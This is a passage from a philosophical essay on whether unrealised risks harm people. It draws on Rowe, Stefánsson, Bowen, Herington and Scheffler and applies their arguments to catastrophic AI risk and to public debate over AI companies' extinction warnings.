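His other objection concerns Raz's account of autonomy. Someone might pick door A without knowing that door B is locked. If she needed at least two open doors, her choice was not autonomous on Raz's account. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that what matters is why a person made her choice. On that kind of view, the choice can be autonomous, because she did not pick A for lack of an alternative. An unknown risk can't affect anyone's reasons, so people who side with Olsaretti have no reason to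 accept Oberdiek's argument. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship, also found Oberdiek's account of how risk reduces autonomy inadequate.

Oberdiek concedes that some risks don't affect autonomy, such as the risk that a trap in a remote forest poses to someone who lives and works in a city. So his version of the thesis depends on where the danger lies in relation to the life someone might lead. This makes AI an awkward case, because a trap leaves a person other safe options, while a system that might kill everyone threatens her equally whether she becomes a nurse or a farmer, stays at home or emigrates. She can still choose between very different lives, and the danger gives her no reason to prefer one of them, which counts against the view that she has lost all autonomy because no option is safe. The trap comparison works better for limited AI dangers, such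 as a flaw in medical software that makes one hospital riskier than another.

### Being a target

Placani thinks some risks harm people by setting back their interest in dignity, meaning their interest in having others treat them as moral equals. In one of her examples, a woman aims at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but can't shoot because a car blocks the view. Placani holds that the mother is already worse off because her daughter has made her a target.

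Placani begins with risks that someone intentionally imposes on people who haven't consented, then narrows her argument to cases where the person also intends the harm. She illustrates the difference with Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag race course to make the race more exciting. He raises the risk on purpose but would be devastated if anyone got hurt. Placani thinks acts like his can also be wrong, but her argument for harm doesn't rely on them.

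An AI developer that knowingly releases a dangerous product is in Martin's position, because it accepts the danger for the sake of something else and doesn't want the catastrophe. Someone who uses an AI system to design a weapon for mass murder, by contrast, falls within Placani's main class of cases. She allows that reckless or negligent risks can also injure dignity but doesn't say which ones do, so her article doesn't settle whether developers harm the public in this way. Her notion of consent also includes what a reasonable person would accept, and a developer would certainly argue that reasonable people would accept its risks in return for the benefits.

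According to Rowe, the wrong Placani identifies doesn't require a risk. If a woman points what she believes is a loaded revolver at a man and pulls the trigger, she insults his dignity even if the gun could never have fired, because she treats his life as hers to gamble with. If the insult harms him, it harms him just as much when there is no objective chance of injury, so the chance of injury isn't what harms him.

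Bowen also finds an imbalance in Placani's account. On that account, the risk of a person dropping a tree on someone may be harmful, while an equal risk of the wind blowing it down on them is not, because the wind can't disrespect anyone. This is strange if the risk itself is supposed to be harmful, but it would be less strange if Placani were really describing the harm of disrespect.

Perry distinguishes a person's core interests, such as life, health, freedom of movement and dignity, from interests she has only because of those. For example, because she has an interest in not being injured, she also has an interest in other people not trying to injure her and not taking risks with her safety. He calls these derived interests second-order and thinks that acting against them doesn't harm her. He admits that this view rests partly on intuition.

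Placani replies that Perry assumes his conclusion, because he supposes from the outset that the risk sets back no core interest. That seems a little unfair, since dignity is on Perry's own list, and he sets it aside to ask whether a risk still harms someone when it causes neither fright nor indignity. Both could agree that an insulting risk harms its victim through the insult, but they would still disagree about whether to describe this as the risk doing harm.

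### A blank cartridge and a bingo machine

Rowe uses two cases to argue that no version of the Risk Harm Thesis can work. They correspond to the two ideas of probability behind belief-relative and fact-relative security. A *subjective* probability is a person's degree of belief. An *objective* probability is a fact about the world, which writers on the ethics of risk usually take to be a relative frequency, such as the proportion of tosses on which a coin lands tails.

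In the first case, Russian Roulette Aggressor, Adam is sitting on a park bench and hasn't noticed Beth, who aims a six-shooter at him, intending to kill him, and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes she has loaded one bullet, but it is a blank. Beth thinks there is a one-in-six chance that Adam will die, but there was never any objective chance of it, because the blank wouldn't have hurt him even if it had fired. The risk existed only in Beth's mind, and Rowe argues that her belief can't by itself set back Adam's interests. He calls this the *interference objection*.

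Rowe's argument is aimed chiefly at Oberdiek, who measures risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would have. Oberdiek could say that a restricted set of options is not a physical thing, so the risk need not make contact with Adam. Rowe answers that the trap on the path restricts Adam's options because it is really there, whereas Beth's mistaken belief makes no part of the park dangerous. If Adam noticed the gun, he would be frightened, but then the harm would come from his fear, and the case would no longer be one of pure risk.

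The objection goes slightly too far if it means that nothing in one person's mind can matter to another. Stefánsson mentions that Adam might have a legitimate interest in Beth's loving him, even though her love would exist only in her mind. He doesn't base his reply to Rowe on this, and doing so would be difficult because love, unlike a stranger's estimate of a probability, is a relationship that people value.

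In the second case the danger is objective. Beth has connected a lottery machine with twenty balls to a gun that will fire at Adam if ball 13 comes up. Rowe calls this Deadly Bingo, and he raises a *timing objection* about when the harm begins. It can't begin when Beth sets up the machine, because there is no risk until she starts it. It can't begin when a ball comes out, because by then Adam is either about to be shot or out of danger. So if the risk harms him, it must do so while the balls are tumbling.

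Suppose that a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, can tell that ball 13 will stay in the machine. Rowe imagines that a guardian who looks after Adam's interests and knows about the prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, because it won't hurt Adam. But if the risk were itself a harm, removing it would be worth something. Rowe also answers the objection that the risk matters because ordinary people can't make such predictions. He says this explanation relies on human ignorance, and so returns to the subjective kind of risk that he has already rejected.

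Stefánsson accepts that both objections work against the two kinds of probability that Rowe considers, at least if the world is deterministic. He proposes a third kind, taken from the philosopher Richard Bradley, in which an objective probability is the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would have if they were as well informed about the relevant facts as possible. No such reasoner needs to exist, and the probability depends on the facts whether or not anybody knows them.

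Stefánsson compares risk in this sense to temperature. Heat can make it unsafe for Beth to go running even if she hasn't looked at a thermometer. In the same way, a high enough probability of a heart attack could set back her interest in safety without her knowledge. This answers the interference objection, because this kind of risk exists outside anyone's mind. The harm to Adam starts when Beth presses the button, if pressing it makes the probability of his death greater than zero.

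The predictor is not a problem for Stefánsson either. If someone can predict with certainty that ball 13 won't come up, the best possible judgement gives it a probability of zero, and Adam is not at risk. The guardian is right to pay nothing, but we can't draw conclusions from her decision about cases that do involve risk. If no perfect prediction is possible, Adam may well be at risk, and Rowe has given no reason why a guardian should refuse to pay something to protect him.

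This is a good answer to Deadly Bingo, but it makes pure risks harder to find. If the world is deterministic and perfect prediction is possible, the probability of anything that never happens was zero all along, so there are no pure risks. Stefánsson says his defence of the thesis holds whether or not the world is deterministic, which seems to require that the best possible judgement could be uncertain even in a deterministic world. Truly random processes avoid this difficulty because, as Oberdiek notes, even complete knowledge would not reveal how they will turn out.

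The temperature comparison also does not answer Perry's objection. It shows that a risk can be a fact about a person's situation, but not that she has an interest in that fact beyond her interest in staying alive. Stefánsson assumes this further interest, which Perry denies, when he speaks of an "interest in safety". He says he finds the thesis plausible on independent grounds, but the article mainly defends it against Rowe.

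### How much harm would a risk do?

Bowen has an objection that would apply to any explanation of why risk is harmful. Suppose someone exposes one victim to a 50 percent chance of electrocution and another to a 25 percent chance. If neither is hurt but risk is harmful, the first victim has presumably been harmed more, which sounds reasonable. But suppose both are electrocuted. If the electrocution has a badness of 100 and the risks count in proportion, at 50 and 25, the first victim's total harm is 150 and the second's is 125. Bowen finds this very hard to believe, because both suffered the same electrocution. He finds it even harder to believe when the danger is natural, as when lightning strikes two people who had different chances of being hit.

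Finkelstein and Placani both saw a difficulty of this kind. They propose that the final injury, if it occurs, absorbs the harm of the risk. Placani compares the earlier harm to a seed, which nobody counts separately from the plant it has grown into. Each victim's total would then be 100.

The arithmetic creates a problem elsewhere, however. The first victim would have suffered a harm of 50 even if she had escaped injury, so the electrocution made her only 50 worse off, while it made the second victim 75 worse off. The same electric shock therefore did more harm to the person who had been safer. Similarly, if an AI catastrophe killed two neighbours, and one of them owned a bunker that had halved her chance of dying, death would have harmed her more than it harmed her neighbour, simply because she had the bunker.

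If we say after an injury that the risk of it was 100 percent, then, as Bowen points out, we must also say that a risk that came to nothing was zero, and pure risks could not harm anyone.

A defender of the thesis can resist the starting intuition. Bowen's victims are all in danger only for a moment, and the verdict may not be the same when the danger lasts for decades. Someone who thinks Bao's ten years with a bad heart were worse than Carol's may also think they would have been worse if both women had then died of heart failure at forty. But for anyone who doesn't already think Bao's years were worse, Bowen's sums are a good reason to doubt that risk adds anything to the harm it threatens.

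He also argues that the Harm View fails even if a modest form of the Risk Harm Thesis survives. Some risks may be harmful, because a few people want safety for its own sake or because some risks restrict autonomy. But far more risks than these matter morally, including risks to babies and to people with quite ordinary desires. So harmfulness can't be the general reason why imposing a risk on someone matters.

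Bowen suggests instead that people have a right that others neither harm them nor come close to harming them. He borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which one ball lies at the bottom of a hole and another balances on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but a slight breeze would have knocked the second one off. The sleeping woman was like the second ball, since the bullet could easily have been in the chamber. Bowen calls this a lack of *safety*, and he denies that safety is part of well-being. If it were, the problem with the two electrocuted victims would return. On this view, the housemate violated the woman's rights without making her worse off.

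### An AI system that was safe all along

Because the two sides use different notions of probability, they can disagree about whether there was any risk to begin with. This seldom matters much in medical practice, but it can matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a company releases a powerful system, and careful people with all the available evidence put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent. Nobody has a method for determining whether the system would cause one. In fact, nothing in it would lead to catastrophe in any circumstances it could realistically meet, and it runs for twenty years before the company retires it. The two sides could still disagree about whether the company put eight billion people at risk.

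On the subjective notion, the company imposed a 5 percent risk. Like Beth with the blank cartridge, it took what looked like a gamble with other people's lives but could not have lost. There may be many objections to the company's conduct, but if Rowe is right, none of them shows that the public lost anything, because the 5 percent described only the state of people's knowledge.

A relative frequency needs a *reference class*, a group of similar cases in which to count. On the frequency view, saying that Beth has a 10 percent risk of a heart attack means that 10 percent of people relevantly like her have one. It is hard to say which group the AI system belongs to. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, so the frequency among all AI systems is zero, but most of them were too weak to cause one. If the group contains only systems with the same abilities, this one may be its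 only member. Counting all powerful new technologies would give another answer. Since there is no reason to prefer one group to the others, there is no single frequency, and it makes no sense to ask whether the frequency was a harm.

Someone might try to supply the missing group by imagining that the company trained the system many times, from different random starting points, and that one run in twenty produced a dangerous system. The odds are the same as in Deadly Bingo, but the draw took place during training and had already produced a safe system by the time the public was exposed to it. Rowe holds that there is no risk at that stage. His reasoning would fit less well if the system's behaviour also depended on chance events after release, such as what users happened to ask it.

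On Stefánsson's notion, risk depends on what an ideally informed reasoner would have believed. If the world is deterministic and perfect prediction is possible, she would have known that no catastrophe was coming, so the probability was zero and the system posed no risk to anyone. This conclusion hardly depends on determinism, because a reasoner who understood the system completely would see that it was harmless even if some events in the wider world were random. Randomness would matter for a different system that could have caused a catastrophe if an unlucky event had set it off. That system might have posed a real risk even though nothing went wrong.

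Nobody in the example could have known the system was safe, so 5 percent may still have been the best possible judgement, depending on what "possible" means. If it means possible for human inspectors with the tools they have, then better tools could lower the risk to the public while the system and everybody's circumstances stayed the same. People would stop being harmed because a laboratory on another continent had invented a better test. Temperature doesn't behave like this, and a notion of risk that did would be open to Rowe's complaint that it measures human ignorance. Stefánsson's defence works best if "possible" has a more demanding meaning, on which the safe system was never a risk.

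So the company clearly imposed a risk only in the subjective sense, and the case that a risk harms people is weakest for risks of that kind. Bowen's idea of safety gives a different result. If the company could easily have ended up with a dangerous system, for example through a slightly different training run, then people came close to disaster and were not safe. He would treat this as a possible violation of their rights, but not as a loss of welfare.

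### People who are exposed and unaware

Many people who would die in an AI catastrophe have probably never thought about it. If pure risk is harmful, they have already lost something. On the Harm View, which Maheshwari describes as popular, imposing a pure risk that harms nobody is not wrong, so whether developers may expose people to such a risk also depends on whether it harms them. Rowe, Perry and Bowen think that imposing a risk can be wrong without being harmful, although Rowe adds that the wrong is less serious without harm.

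If Rowe, Perry and Bowen are right, unaware people lose nothing simply by being at risk, as long as the catastrophe does not come. On Stefánsson's view, some of them may be losing a great deal, depending on how dangerous present and future systems really are. At least in the cases people worry about most, nobody can yet tell a safe system from a dangerous one that by luck has not yet caused a catastrophe. So even a convinced supporter of Stefánsson's view could tell Lena only that, if the danger is real, she has been harmed. Rowe similarly says that an objective version of the thesis would be hard to use as a guide to action, because people typically can't find out what objective risks they are imposing.

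The desire-based view gives a more definite answer in Lena's case, if it counts what she would want if she learned about the danger. It applies less well to an infant, who is just as exposed but has no views about risk. Placani's view covers infants, but only when someone's conduct denies their equal worth, and anyone applying it to AI developers must show this case by case.

On balance, the arguments against the Risk Harm Thesis look stronger. Stefánsson has shown that an unknown risk can be a real feature of someone's situation, and Rowe's two cases don't rule out every version of the thesis. But Bowen's objections about desires and about the size of the harm don't depend on any particular notion of probability, and the replies to them are weaker. Someone who is sure that safety is good in itself, and not only because it protects other goods, can still hold that a risk makes people worse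 off even if they are unaware of it. But she would need to defend that conviction directly, because nothing about the nature of risk establishes it.

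## The view that only people who know of the danger lose by it

Anyone who defends safety as good in itself needs a theory of well-being that allows for it. Herington once defended this view, arguing in 2017 that the mere risk of climate-related harm was itself a harm because it undermined the security of the people at risk. Mintz-Woo's *Security and Distribution, or Should You Care about Merely Possible Losses?* (2018) challenged him. Herington's reply, *Security, Planning and Justice* (2018), sums up the challenge as the claim that standard theories of well-being already explain what is bad about believing oneself to be in danger, and that the value of objective security is an illusion.

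By the time Herington published the story of Ava, Bao and Carol in 2019, he had given up the objective half of his earlier claim, at least for judgements made once the outcome is known. He now held that believing oneself safe and feeling safe both make a life better, while actually being safe helps only by making later losses less likely. If he is right, only people who believe in or fear the threat of AI catastrophe have already lost something to it, whether or not the danger is real.

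He gets there by elimination, going through the main theories of well-being to see whether any of them makes Bao's life worse than Carol's.

### Feeling safe

Hedonists hold that one life is better than another only if it contains more happiness or less suffering, so nothing can harm a person without affecting her experience. Bao's defect affected nobody's experience, so on this view it harmed nobody. Ava presumably spent ten years afraid, and hedonists can easily explain why that was bad for her. Epicurus thought happiness consisted of freedom from bodily pain and *ataraxia*, the calm of someone who has what she needs and no reason to fear the future. Non-hedonists can also accept that Ava's fear was bad for her if they think feeling good is one of the things that make a life go well.

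One objection is that people seek out fear when they watch horror films or climb mountains. Daemen adds that some fear is enjoyable just before a phone call with a job interview result. Herington replies that such fear is brief, and that the danger is either simulated or fairly small. People enjoy it when they are otherwise secure. Those who live with lasting threats to their basic needs often describe the feeling as oppressive, and nobody seems to find it exhilarating.

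Hedonism counts only feelings, so it implies that a calm woman who believes AI will probably kill her, but rarely dwells on it, has lost nothing. Herington needs a different theory to show that her belief makes her worse off.

### Wanting to be safe

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Finkelstein's argument that risk is a harm needs such a theory, and Herington admits that it has some appeal. Few people regret paying for insurance they never used, which suggests that they wanted the protection and not only the payout. But he thinks that a defender must choose between two versions of the theory and that neither works.

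One version counts the desires people actually have. On this version, Bao's life was worse because her wish to be free from risk went unmet for ten years. But it also implies that a woman benefits from drinking a glass of awful sherry if she wants it because she thinks it is a delicious chardonnay. Herington also objects to counting satisfied desires that nobody notices. He imagines seeing an attractive stranger on the subway and hoping the attraction is mutual. It is, but both stay stony-faced and get off at different stops. He finds it implausible that the stranger's attraction to him made his life any better.

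Herington acknowledges that intuitions differ about whether a satisfied desire benefits someone who doesn't know it is satisfied. A mother who has lost touch with her son may want above all for him to be happy, and many people would say she is better off if he is, even if she never hears about it. Herington also considers a variant on which a person benefits when she wants something and believes she has it, whether or not she does. On that variant, Bao, who believed she was safe, was better off than Ava and as well off as Carol.

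The other version counts only what a person would want if she were rational and fully informed. This handles the sherry case but brings back the problem of the vanishing risk, since a fully informed Bao would know that her defect was never going to hurt her. A defender can still give Bowen's answer, that good information need not include the outcome, but must then accept a less complete idealisation. Herington adds that belief-relative security does not have this problem. Someone who knew everything about Ava's future and wished her well would still want her to believe that she was going to live, because believing otherwise would disrupt her plans.

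### Friends who would stay

Other theories list things that are good for people whatever they want, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. Some of these goods depend on what would happen in circumstances that never arise. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls these robust goods. If someone is kind to you but would abandon you if you lost your money, he isn't your friend, even if you never lose it. One might likewise hold that Bao was never really healthy, because her health depended on luck.

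The first of Herington's two replies is that a good can be secure without being robust. Security concerns how likely you are to keep something in the future, whereas robustness concerns what you would have now if things were different. Suppose your companion is kind to you only because you are rich, and your fortune is so large and well invested that you are sure to keep it. His kindness is secure, but he is still not a friend, because he would not be kind to you if you were poor.

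He also points out that there are few robust goods, and that they don't need to survive every possible change. Having someone's love requires that her care would survive changes in her mood or inclinations, but not that it would survive a stroke or an earthquake. On Pettit's account, these goods protect people from the arbitrary will of others, and a heart defect has no will. A company with the power to endanger everyone does make choices, so Pettit's idea may apply to AI developers, but it would concern their relationship to the public, however large or small the public's chance of dying.

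### Planning a life

The most promising argument for objective security comes from John (2011), in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being*. He denies that security is valuable only as freedom from fear and ties it instead to what limited creatures need in order to act. It belongs with perfectionism, a family of theories on which living well means exercising distinctively human capacities, including the capacity to plan. As Herington reconstructs it, the argument runs like this:

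1. A person who can't make reasonable plans is worse off.
2. A person can't make reasonable plans unless she can reasonably take it for granted that her vital needs will be met. (A vital need is anything without which she would fall below a normal level of physical functioning.)
3. If her vital needs are objectively at grave risk, she can't reasonably take this for granted.
4. So a person whose vital needs are objectively at grave risk is worse off.

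John builds on Michael Bratman's theory of planning, in which a plan commits a person to an end without settling every step. Someone can plan to mark exams this afternoon without deciding which to mark first. But if she believes she has to collect them from the office, her plan is rational only if she intends to collect them and believes she can. John adds that a plan is *reasonable* only if the beliefs behind it are likely to be true, whether or not the planner knows how likely they are. Every plan requires the planner to stay alive, so a hidden heart defect makes all of Bao's longer plans unreasonable.

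Herington answers with a fourth woman, Dina. Like Ava, she believes she has a heart defect with a 30 percent chance of killing her each year, but she is healthy and has plenty of evidence that she is. Because of their beliefs, both women make only short, sketchy plans and achieve very little. They die at the same age after outwardly identical lives. On John's view, Dina was better off because her vital needs were secure. (The published article names Ava here, but that must be a slip.) Herington thinks this verdict is mistaken, since Dina was no more able than Ava to plan a career. She could have planned one if she had taken the evidence seriously, but that was no use to her.

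Dina's case shows that being safe isn't enough for planning. To show that it isn't necessary either, Herington returns to why planning might matter apart from its results, and considers three explanations. Planning may give people self-knowledge, because a woman who plans to do something knows what she intends. It may be part of achievement, since building a business that earns a million dollars is an achievement and inheriting a million isn't. Or it may tie the stages of a life together, so that a person governs herself over time. All three require her plans to be consistent and to fit her beliefs, but none requires those beliefs to be well founded, so Bao had everything that was valuable about planning.

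Herington's reply to John seems right about achievement. John could say that Bao's success was partly luck, because if she began a four-year degree at thirty, she had only a 24 percent chance of living to finish it. She was lucky to survive, but she earned the degree through her own work, and it would be odd to think less of it on learning about her heart condition. Daemen, who disagrees with Herington about much else, accepts his case against John.

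### Which plans survive which risks

Herington says that Ava and Dina can't rationally make complex plans because neither believes she is likely to be alive in more than a year or two. The arithmetic supports his claim. If the risk of death is 30 percent every year, the chance of surviving two years is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent.

A risk of 1 percent a year is a very different matter. The chance of surviving thirty years is then about 74 percent, and it takes 69 years for the chance to fall to a half. At 5 percent a year, it takes between thirteen and fourteen years. The table gives the chance of living to complete three common plans, leaving out every other cause of death:

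| Plan | Length | At 30% a year | At 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A degree | 4 years | 24% | 96% |
| Raising a child to adulthood | 18 years | 0.16% | 83% |
| Saving for a pension | 30 years | 0.002% | 74% |

Whether a plan is still rational depends on what it requires now, when the benefits arrive, and how large they are. A pension is the simplest case, because nearly all the benefit comes at the end. If a saver has a 1 percent chance each year of dying, money she sets aside for thirty years has to be worth about 1.35 times as much to her then as it is now to make up for that risk. Many savers would accept that. If the chance is 30 percent a year, the money has to be worth about 44,000 times as much, so Ava should spend it now.

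Studying for a degree has some value at the time if the student enjoys it. Ava might sensibly enrol in a course she enjoys, but not in one she hates and would take only for the later salary, unless that salary were enormous. If the risk is 1 percent a year, it hardly changes the decision.

Children are harder to include in this calculation because the rewards of having them begin before they turn eighteen, and because they have interests of their own. At 30 percent a year, Ava would more likely than not die before her child's second birthday, though someone else could raise the child. If the danger were human extinction at 1 percent a year, the child would be in danger too, and would have an 83 percent chance of reaching eighteen, counting only the risk from AI. Through most of history, people had children whose chances of reaching eighteen were worse than that. Omar, who gave up on having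 a family because of AI, must either believe the risk is much higher or think it wrong to bring a child into even this much danger. If he thinks it wrong, his reason is moral, and he has not lost the ability to plan.

The lower figure is close to what some insiders say they believe. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes a September 2026 post in which Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, but the risk may not be even. If people were safe from AI after the decade, the chance of reaching a pension in thirty years would be 90 percent rather than 74. If systems became more dangerous every year, it would be lower than 74.

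An extinction risk also differs from Ava's because it would leave no survivors. Ava can save for a partner or a child, and can work on a book that others will finish. Starting a pension for herself would be irrational, but taking out life insurance would not. Someone who expects everyone to die together has no such reason to save.

Daemen thinks Herington has overstated what planning requires. People often make conditional plans. A woman can plan to start a family if she finds a caring partner, without believing that she will find one. The plan would be irrational only if she believed that she wouldn't. Daemen argues that Ava likewise needn't believe that she will live, as long as she doesn't believe that she will definitely die. This seems correct, and survival is an especially easy condition to plan around, because the only thing people need to plan for in case they die is providing for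 others.

A believed danger rarely destroys the ability to plan, but it changes how much it makes sense to give up now for the sake of later. Ava can still plan a thirty-year career on the condition that she lives, but she would be foolish to make large sacrifices for it, and many of the best things people do require large sacrifices early on. That is a loss even if she feels perfectly calm, and Herington's view includes this loss while hedonism leaves it out. At a believed risk of 1 percent a year, the loss looks small, and most of what such a person suffers will come from fear rather than from plans that no longer make sense.

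### Whether it would be kinder to hide the danger

On Herington's view, the laboratory that mixed up the scans did Bao a favour. She had a better decade than Ava because she didn't know the truth, and a deliberate switch would have been just as good for her. An AI company could reason in the same way. If only people who know of the danger lose by it, and the company thinks that disaster will probably not come, keeping quiet might be considerate.

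Herington discusses a related objection about people with a "false sense of security", who feel safe and therefore take bad risks. He replies that this may leave them worse off later, when they come to harm, but not while they feel safe. He adds that the objection confuses beliefs with feelings. Accurate beliefs help people plan, whereas fear interferes with their thinking. It would be best to know the facts and stay calm, so his view favours telling people the truth in a way that frightens them as little as possible, and gives no general support to keeping them ignorant.

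Bao's ignorance turned out well because her heart held out, which nobody could have predicted. But whoever decides to conceal a danger has to decide before the outcome is known, when ignorance may deprive people of the chance to get treatment or, in the case of AI, to demand precautions. In his reply to Mintz-Woo, Herington argues that anyone who gives priority to the worse off already has reason to care about people's objective security *ex ante*, even if the danger never ends up affecting their lives.

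These replies don't cover a danger that nobody can do anything about. If Ava's defect was untreatable and she had nothing to arrange, Herington's view does imply that she would have been better off not knowing. Some people would want to know anyway, and they may have a right to. But Herington's claim is only about benefits, and having a right to the truth doesn't mean that learning it is a benefit.

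One person can do almost nothing with the knowledge that AI is dangerous, but many people together might do a lot. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for helping develop modern AI, told New Humanist in 2025 that public awareness is "one of the most important factors" in managing catastrophic AI risk. If he is right, each person who learns of the danger may lose some peace of mind and gain little from her own knowledge, but everyone benefits when enough people know. A company that hid the danger would spare people the worry but also take away their means of reducing the danger.

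Awareness of the danger can also do harm. According to the same magazine article, frightened democracies resort to emergency powers and pass rushed laws that outlast the panic. That is a reason to tell people about the danger carefully, but a poor reason to keep it secret, since a public that discovers it has been misled is unlikely to be calmer.

### Fear without good reason

Ava and Dina lost the same things, although Ava was in danger and Dina had good evidence that she wasn't. Some readers will think that a fear so easily avoided should count for less. Daemen relates this thought to the Stoics, who held that fear is always inappropriate, and to Aristotle, who thought that a good life includes feeling fear at the right times and in the right way. She suggests that a rightful sense of security may be worth more in itself than a false one, which fits her later thesis, where she requires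 calm to be connected to the facts.

Herington would not discount Dina's fear, which kept her awake as much as Ava's did and was just as bad for her. This seems right about her welfare, but the worry behind the objection is probably about what other people owe her. A heart specialist who might owe Ava an operation owes Dina only a conversation. One can accept that two people are equally badly off and still think they have different claims and are best helped in different ways.

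A fear can also be reasonable when the danger isn't there. Suppose the laboratory had sent Dina someone else's scan and she had no other evidence. She would have been as healthy as before, but anyone in her place would have been afraid. Whether a fear is reasonable depends on the evidence a person has, and most people's evidence about AI consists of what experts tell them. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told a BBC interviewer that Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable". A viewer with no training in the subject who believed him and slept badly was not being unreasonable, even if Hinton was wrong.

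The same article objects that journalists barely questioned where such claims come from and assumed that the technology's makers must know best. If that assumption is false, listeners' fear may still be reasonable, but whoever misinformed them is to blame for it.

### Who answers for the fear

Hubinger was responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had resigned and written on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". If only knowledge of a danger causes a present loss, Coxon and Hubinger seem to have harmed everyone they frightened, while an engineer who kept building the same systems and said nothing has so far harmed nobody. That seems wrong as a complete account of responsibility.

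Newport, a computer scientist, blames Anthropic both for building AI and for how it talks about the dangers. He calls the rhetoric "brazen" and "anti-humanist", and he is angry that people who say they may be building something that could kill everyone show no interest in stopping. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the real danger comes from a narrow class of these agents that run for days unsupervised, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks the companies could stop working on this class with almost no effect on projected revenue, and guesses that they carry on because of a quasi-religious faith in superintelligence. So he doesn't accuse them of warning people for profit.

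Kayser-Bril's (2026) article for AlgorithmWatch, *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to bad news about smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to a possible future catastrophe, which makes documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He notes that executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them kept to it. This is suggestive, but it is evidence only about who benefited. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement is less likely than executives noticing that the story worked and continuing to use it.

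In October 2026, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng listed three motives for making frightening claims about AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). He said such claims bring publicity, persuade investors that the technology is powerful, and encourage governments to pass rules that keep out free competitors. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes a similar charge. Serazio (2026) is more careful in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and that the risk may still be real.

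In reply, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* gives good reasons to think that the warnings are sincere. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Experts outside the companies are worried too. According to the blog, over half of the 1,580 AI researchers in one survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. (New Humanist cites a survey with a median of 5 percent, so the result apparently depends on the survey or the question.) This is evidence against a marketing plot, but it doesn't answer Serazio's point, because a sincere warning can still bring in investors. It also makes Newport's complaint more serious, since people who believe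 their own warnings know what they are risking.

In the heart scan story, the doctor caused Ava's fear in the sense that she would have felt none if he hadn't told her about her defect, but nobody would blame him for it. Now suppose that a drug caused the defect, and that its manufacturer had known about this side effect. People who take dangerous drugs tend to find out sooner or later, so their fear is a foreseeable result of selling the drug, and the manufacturer should answer for it, whoever breaks the news. The doctor would share the responsibility only if he had carelessly got the facts wrong, for instance by telling Ava that her risk was 60 percent when the scan showed 30.

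An AI company whose leaders warn the public is in the position of both the manufacturer and the doctor. If the danger is as great as they say, the company is responsible for people's fear because it is helping to create the danger. If Ng is right and there is no such danger, careless or self-serving warnings have put healthy people in Dina's position, and the company is responsible for frightening them. This doesn't mean the leaders should have kept quiet. People can fairly object to a company building something it believes is dangerous, and they could also object if it hid that belief.

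People who warn from outside the companies are more like the doctor. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. If he and Bengio report the evidence fairly, the fear that follows is not their fault, even if no catastrophe comes. They would be at fault if they exaggerated, but that is hard to show without an agreed probability to compare their estimates with.

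## Whether the prospect of humanity's end makes present lives worse

Someone who expects to die peacefully next year has little reason to fear an AI catastrophe for her own sake, and few plans it could upset. But she might still lose something if she learned that humanity would end soon after her death. Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that most people would, because much of what they care about depends on other people living after them. He calls this continued existence of others the "afterlife". His lectures form the core of *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), which includes replies by four other philosophers.

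### An asteroid and an infertile world

Scheffler asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal life span, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Although they would not live to see the collision, he expects that hardly anyone would be indifferent to it and that most would feel what he calls, in deliberate understatement, "profound dismay". He also doubts that many people would weigh the joy the collision would prevent against the suffering it would prevent before deciding whether to be upset.

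The news would also affect what they did with their remaining years. A cancer researcher would have reason to give up, both because the cure may be decades away and because even a cure discovered tomorrow would help people only until the asteroid arrived. Political campaigners and engineers would face similar problems. Novelists would soon have no readers, and fewer couples would want a baby who could outlive them by thirty days at most. Yet people don't abandon such work merely because they themselves will die, and researchers willingly look for cures they don't expect to see.

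Love could explain all this, since the asteroid would kill everyone's children and friends. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can reach old age, and the species will then die out. People become listless and depressed once they believe the infertility is permanent. The government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex. The main character, an Oxford don, rarely gets pleasure from books, music or wine, and when he does he can't tell it from pain.

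Scheffler doesn't need every detail to be right. His *afterlife conjecture* is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and care less about them.

If he is right, people are less self-centred than they think. Everyone alive today will be dead before long, and no government treats that as an emergency. The infertile world differs only in that nobody new is born. In one respect, then, the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to people than their own survival. They can keep finding their activities worthwhile while knowing that they will die, but might not if they knew that humanity would die out.

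Scheffler rejects the cynical view that the last generation would worry only about who will nurse them in old age. He imagines giving them robot carers, and finds it incredible that they would then face the end of humanity as calmly as people now face their own deaths. The people in the novel may be suffering from shock, because they grew up expecting humanity to continue, but Scheffler thinks that people who had always known they were the last generation would be no happier, since they would never have gained confidence in their activities. He admits that these are guesses about an imaginary world.

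### Losing confidence and losing value

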